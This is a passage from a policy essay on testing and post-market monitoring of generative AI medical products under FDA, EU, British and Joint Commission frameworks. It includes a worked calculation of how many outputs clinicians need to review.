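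The standard tests, called benchmarks, would cover up to ten areas, chosen to suit the product. For safety, testers would measure how quickly the AI recognises an emergency as a conversation develops, and whether it wrongly reassures people. Sending everyone to hospital would also count as a failure. Other tests would check whether the AI asks the right follow-up questions, calculates doses correctly, and gives consistent answers to reworded questions. The communication area includes automation bias, which a benchmark could hardly measure without human users.

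Companies would test the finished product as people will use it, including its instructions and safeguards, and not just the underlying model. They would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using one or more of five methods:

- run the product on records of real patients;
- run it alongside ordinary care, with its outputs hidden from clinicians (shadow deployment);
- have trained actors play patients;
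- have clinicians judge its outputs on real cases;
- run a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

Not every product would need the last of these. The FDA also gives no sample size for this stage. It asks commenters how to set one, because the usual calculations may not suit such studies. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the hard part. She also points out that the FDA doesn't discuss how a company should write the product requirements that are supposed to determine its pass marks.

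Whether a product passes depends on what it is compared with as well as on the sample. Where no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests comparing the product with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice. The two could give very different results, because a panel's consensus would usually be a stricter standard. In the Penda audit, physicians found treatment errors in 57% of visits without AI, so a product could match the typical clinician there and still make treatment errors in about half of visits.

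### Who may judge the outputs

Companies would choose their test methods, scoring rubrics, expert adjudicators and pass marks in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). This would stop them from loosening the rubric after seeing the results.

The adjudicators, who would decide whether an output was acceptable, would have to be independent of both the company selling the product and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics quotes the FDA as writing that this requirement "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM." A company whose product runs on an OpenAI model therefore could not use another OpenAI model as its adjudicator. Doctronic's own physicians, who reviewed the renewals in Utah, would not meet this standard either.

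Innolitics welcomes AI adjudicators and suggests that experts label 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, with an AI judge trained on their labels grading from then on. The benefit depends on how well the judge predicts the experts' verdicts, measured by R². Suppose the judge grades all 10,000 reports and experts check a random 1,000. Kim's formula for combining the two sets of grades gives a result as precise as about 2,700 expert reviews if R² is 0.7, but only about 1,090 if R² is 0.09, as it was for GPT-5.4-nano.

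In an earlier proposal to the FDA, Innolitics suggested that engineers and radiologists audit the AI judge, with a pass mark above 95%. That mark would be too easy to meet in a safety review, because when unsafe outputs are rare, a judge could pass by calling everything safe.

### What the FDA has long asked of expert readers

The FDA has long demanded independence. Its guidance on software that marks suspicious areas on scans, first issued in 2012, covers reader studies, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software. Companies score these readings against reference labels, which may come from a biopsy, a follow-up scan or, where nothing better exists, a panel of clinicians.

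If clinicians set the labels, the FDA recommends that companies report how many took part, their specialty and experience, the instructions they received, and what patient information they saw. Companies should also explain how they combined the clinicians' verdicts and allowed for disagreement. The clinicians who set the labels should not serve as readers in the study, because that would bias the results.

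The guidance fixes no number of experts. Companies often use three radiologists, or two with a third to settle disagreements.

Hospitals could apply the same rules to audits after release, though they don't have to. The Davis physicians who rated drafts of their own notes would not count as independent judges by the standards of a reader study.

### Watching a product in use

For products already on sale, the FDA describes three kinds of monitoring that companies could combine.

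Companies could repeat the original benchmarks and compare the results with the pass marks set before sale. This works well for detecting a change in the model, especially if they keep the same cases. Suppose a product answers 950 of 1,000 cases correctly before an update and 930 afterwards. Chance could plausibly explain the drop if the two sets of cases were different. But if the cases were the same, with 30 newly wrong and 10 newly right, chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 0.2% of the time.

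The benchmarks can also become too easy, or leak into a newer model's training data. The product's score would then stay high even if its answers to real patients got worse.

In the retrospective audit described earlier, independent clinicians could periodically review a sample of real inputs and outputs. Testing before sale is difficult because testers have to imagine every question a patient might ask. Auditors avoid this problem by drawing a random sample of the questions patients did ask. Neither Innolitics nor Lenz reports a suggested sample size or review rate for these audits.

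Drift monitoring uses software to look for changes in an AI system's inputs, outputs or performance. It can cover every output cheaply and might detect that a chatbot has begun sending fewer people to emergency care, but a person would still have to find out whether that was a fault.

The FDA asks whether AI agents could do some of this monitoring. It also asks what should happen when the developer of the underlying model changes it, since the company selling the medical product may not have chosen the change or know about it. One idea is a voluntary, confidential file in which model developers would give the FDA information about their models and commit to announcing updates. The FDA notes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

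Innolitics has proposed rerunning a test every night to catch unannounced changes. That would keep the delay in detecting them short, but a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Nightly testing would need a stricter threshold or a method designed for repeated checks.

### Less certainty before sale

The FDA is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which proposed this at an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2024, calls it the most important idea in the paper. Day 2 of the meeting focused on monitoring generative AI after sale, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024).

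Innolitics argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. It says monitoring after release is ongoing and covers the versions and patients that matter. Innolitics sells help with this kind of testing, but its argument has some force, because a product used by thousands of patients soon generates more evidence than most companies could afford to collect before launch.

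But patients bear the risk while that evidence accumulates. Suppose a company finds no serious errors in its tests before sale. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1% if it tested 300 cases, or 0.1% if it tested 3,000. If the product then handles 50,000 consultations in its first quarter, that could mean up to 500 serious errors after the smaller test, or up to 50 after the larger one.

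How soon clinicians review the outputs therefore matters. At an error rate of 1%, a perfect reviewer has a 95% chance of finding at least one error in 299 random outputs. About 38 serious errors will have reached patients if clinicians read those outputs at the end of the first week, and about 500 if they wait until the end of the quarter. A company could reduce the risk further by starting with a small group of patients and having clinicians check every output before release, as Utah did.

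Lenz notes that the FDA has long said it might accept data collected after sale to answer some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but has been reluctant to do so. That reluctance seems sensible unless the monitoring comes with a firm date, a threshold for action and someone with the power to suspend the product. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal authority.

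### Who should monitor, and who should answer for errors?

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and their advice varied widely. Much of the disagreement is about who should do the work.

Groups representing hospitals and doctors asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

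The same argument had come up a year earlier, after the FDA asked the public in September 2025 how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, with answers due by 1 December. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* suggested that a company might describe using both automatic alerts for changes in the data and periodic review by radiologists. According to MedTech Dive, hospitals and medical groups replied that AI devices need monitoring after sale but that manufacturers should do it.

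Manufacturers have a clear advantage over a single hospital because they can pool data. To have a 95% chance of finding an error that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, reviewers who never miss an error must read about 30,000 outputs. A hospital that reads 500 a month would need five years. Sixty such hospitals using the same product could do it in one month if somebody combined their results.

But manufacturers can't do this review alone, because the hospital holds the recordings, laboratory results and records of later admissions that reveal a missing allergy or a harmful renewal. Manufacturers also have a commercial interest in a low error rate, so the FDA's suggestion that independent clinicians judge the sample is important. A sensible arrangement would be for the hospital to supply a random sample with the records needed to check it, the manufacturer to pay for the review, and independent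 experts to judge the outputs.

The MDMA, a lobbying group for medical device manufacturers, told the FDA in 2025 that "locked" AI models, which don't change by themselves, may carry lower risk and may not need monitoring after sale. But equipment, drug guidelines and patients can still change after a locked model is released. In the Royal College of Radiologists' example, an upgrade to a mammography system tripled the share of scans that an AI product flagged.

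In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants clear criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. Without them, it argues, companies could describe similar products differently and FDA reviewers would have no common standard. The Chamber seems right about this, and also in its warning that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the actual risk.

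The Chamber is less convincing on human review. It wants the FDA to consider whether a person checks the output before anyone acts on it, and how qualified that person is. A reviewer can lower the risk, but the physicians in Biro's experiment were qualified and still missed most of the faulty drafts. The FDA would have a better reason to rank a product with human review as lower risk if the company had measured how many errors its intended users catch.

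### Monitoring under EU and British law

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the manufacturer of a medical device must monitor it throughout its life and have a written plan for collecting and analysing experience with it. The plan must include "threshold values" for reassessing whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. It must also explain how the manufacturer will identify a statistically significant increase in incidents, and over what period.

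These requirements come closer to a statistical standard than anything in the FDA's paper, but they set no sample size. They also concern incidents, so a manufacturer could apply a good statistical test to complaints alone. If users notice only one in ten wrong outputs, the manufacturer will take far longer to detect a rise in errors than if experts had read a random sample.

Manufacturers must report most serious incidents within 15 days, and deaths or unexpected serious declines in health within 10 days. They must also write periodic safety reports for medium- and high-risk devices, every year for the higher classes and at least every two years for class IIa, which includes much diagnostic software. The law does not require human review of a sample of outputs.

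Article 72 of the AI Act will add a similar duty for high-risk AI systems, but the Act's high-risk rules will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. The provider, usually the manufacturer, must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. A device manufacturer may include this in its existing monitoring plan. Article 72 does not mention human review or a sample size.

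Article 26 will also require hospitals to monitor the system according to the manufacturer's instructions, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A manufacturer could therefore write a sampling procedure into the instructions, and the hospital would have to follow it. This is probably the most direct way for human review to become a duty under the Act.

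Great Britain's new rules for monitoring medical devices after release took effect on 16 June 2025 and largely resemble the EU's. Manufacturers must have a monitoring plan, look for trends and write periodic reports. The deadline for reporting most serious incidents fell from 30 days to 15. The rules set no rate for human review, and they do not apply to AI scribes that the regulator considers outside device law.

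### The Joint Commission's guidance for hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, asks hospitals to do more of the work. In September 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. The guidance is voluntary and not an accreditation standard. It covers seven areas, including governance, staff training, ongoing quality monitoring and confidential reporting of AI safety events.

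Under the guidance, hospitals should ask vendors how they tested a product and whether the test patients resembled the hospital's own. After deployment, hospitals should check the product regularly, track relevant outcomes, and report problems to hospital leaders and the vendor. The checks should be more thorough when the AI is closer to decisions about patients' care. The guidance leaves hospitals to decide how many outputs to review, how often, and who should review them.

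That flexibility helps small hospitals, but it also lets a hospital count a yearly look at a dashboard as monitoring. A hospital could follow the guidance and still not know how often its AI scribe omits an allergy.

| Text | Who monitors | Does it name human review of outputs? | Rate or sample size | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA discussion paper | Presumably the manufacturer | Yes, periodic review of a sample by independent clinicians | None | None, a request for comments |
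| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | No | None, but requires thresholds and a statistical method for incidents | Binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Provider, with data from hospitals | No | None | Binding on medical devices from August 2028 |
| Great Britain's 2025 rules | Manufacturer | No | None | Binding |
| Joint Commission guidance | Hospital, with information from the vendor | Not as a sampled review | None | Voluntary |

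The 10% rule for cervical smears and Utah's 5–10% of renewals remain unusual. A single percentage for all medical AI would make little sense, because the errors it could detect would depend on the volume of outputs. Regulators could instead require companies to state what error rate their review can detect and how soon, but none of these texts does so.

### A plan an organisation could defend

Without an official rate, an organisation has to justify its own. It could start from the harm it most needs to detect. For example, a hospital whose AI system drafts 10,000 patient messages a month might want a 95% chance each quarter of finding at least one unsafe message if one in 200 is unsafe. If tests with deliberately planted errors suggest that its reviewers recognise two-thirds of unsafe messages, they would need to read about 900 randomly chosen messages a quarter, or 300 a month, which is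 3% of the total. At 2.4 minutes each, that would take about 36 hours of clinicians' time a quarter.

The plan should state in advance what staff will do when reviewers find a problem. After any confirmed unsafe message, they should contact the patient if necessary and search for similar cases. A decision about the whole system needs a higher threshold. If the hospital tolerates one unsafe message in 1,000, it could investigate the overall rate whenever the quarterly sample contains at least three, which would cause a false alarm in about 2% of quarters. If the rate rose to one in 200, the chance of an alarm would be 58% in one quarter and 82% over two. If that is too slow, the hospital would have to pay for more reviews.

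Reading messages that patients or software have flagged is also worthwhile, but the hospital should record those separately so they don't distort the rate. For the random sample, the plan should list the reviewers' qualifications and employers. The most credible reviewers would be clinicians who neither work for the vendor nor approved the message. A second clinician could read a random subset without seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

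The contract should require the vendor to announce any change to the underlying model, and the hospital or vendor should rerun a fixed set of test cases before the new version drafts messages for patients. Passing these tests does not show that the new version has the same error rate as the old one, so the hospital should also review more messages in the first weeks after the update.

Reviewers can find omissions in messages only if the hospital keeps the patient's original question and the relevant record. For a scribe, the hospital needs to keep the recordings of the sampled visits. The hospital should also name the person who reports serious incidents and the person who can switch the system off.

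The plan should also state which errors it will probably miss. With 900 reviews a quarter and the same reviewers, the hospital would have only about a 6% chance of finding an error that occurs once in 10,000 messages. If that error could kill someone, a hard limit in the software or a targeted search of high-risk messages would be a better use of the budget than a few hundred more random reviews.
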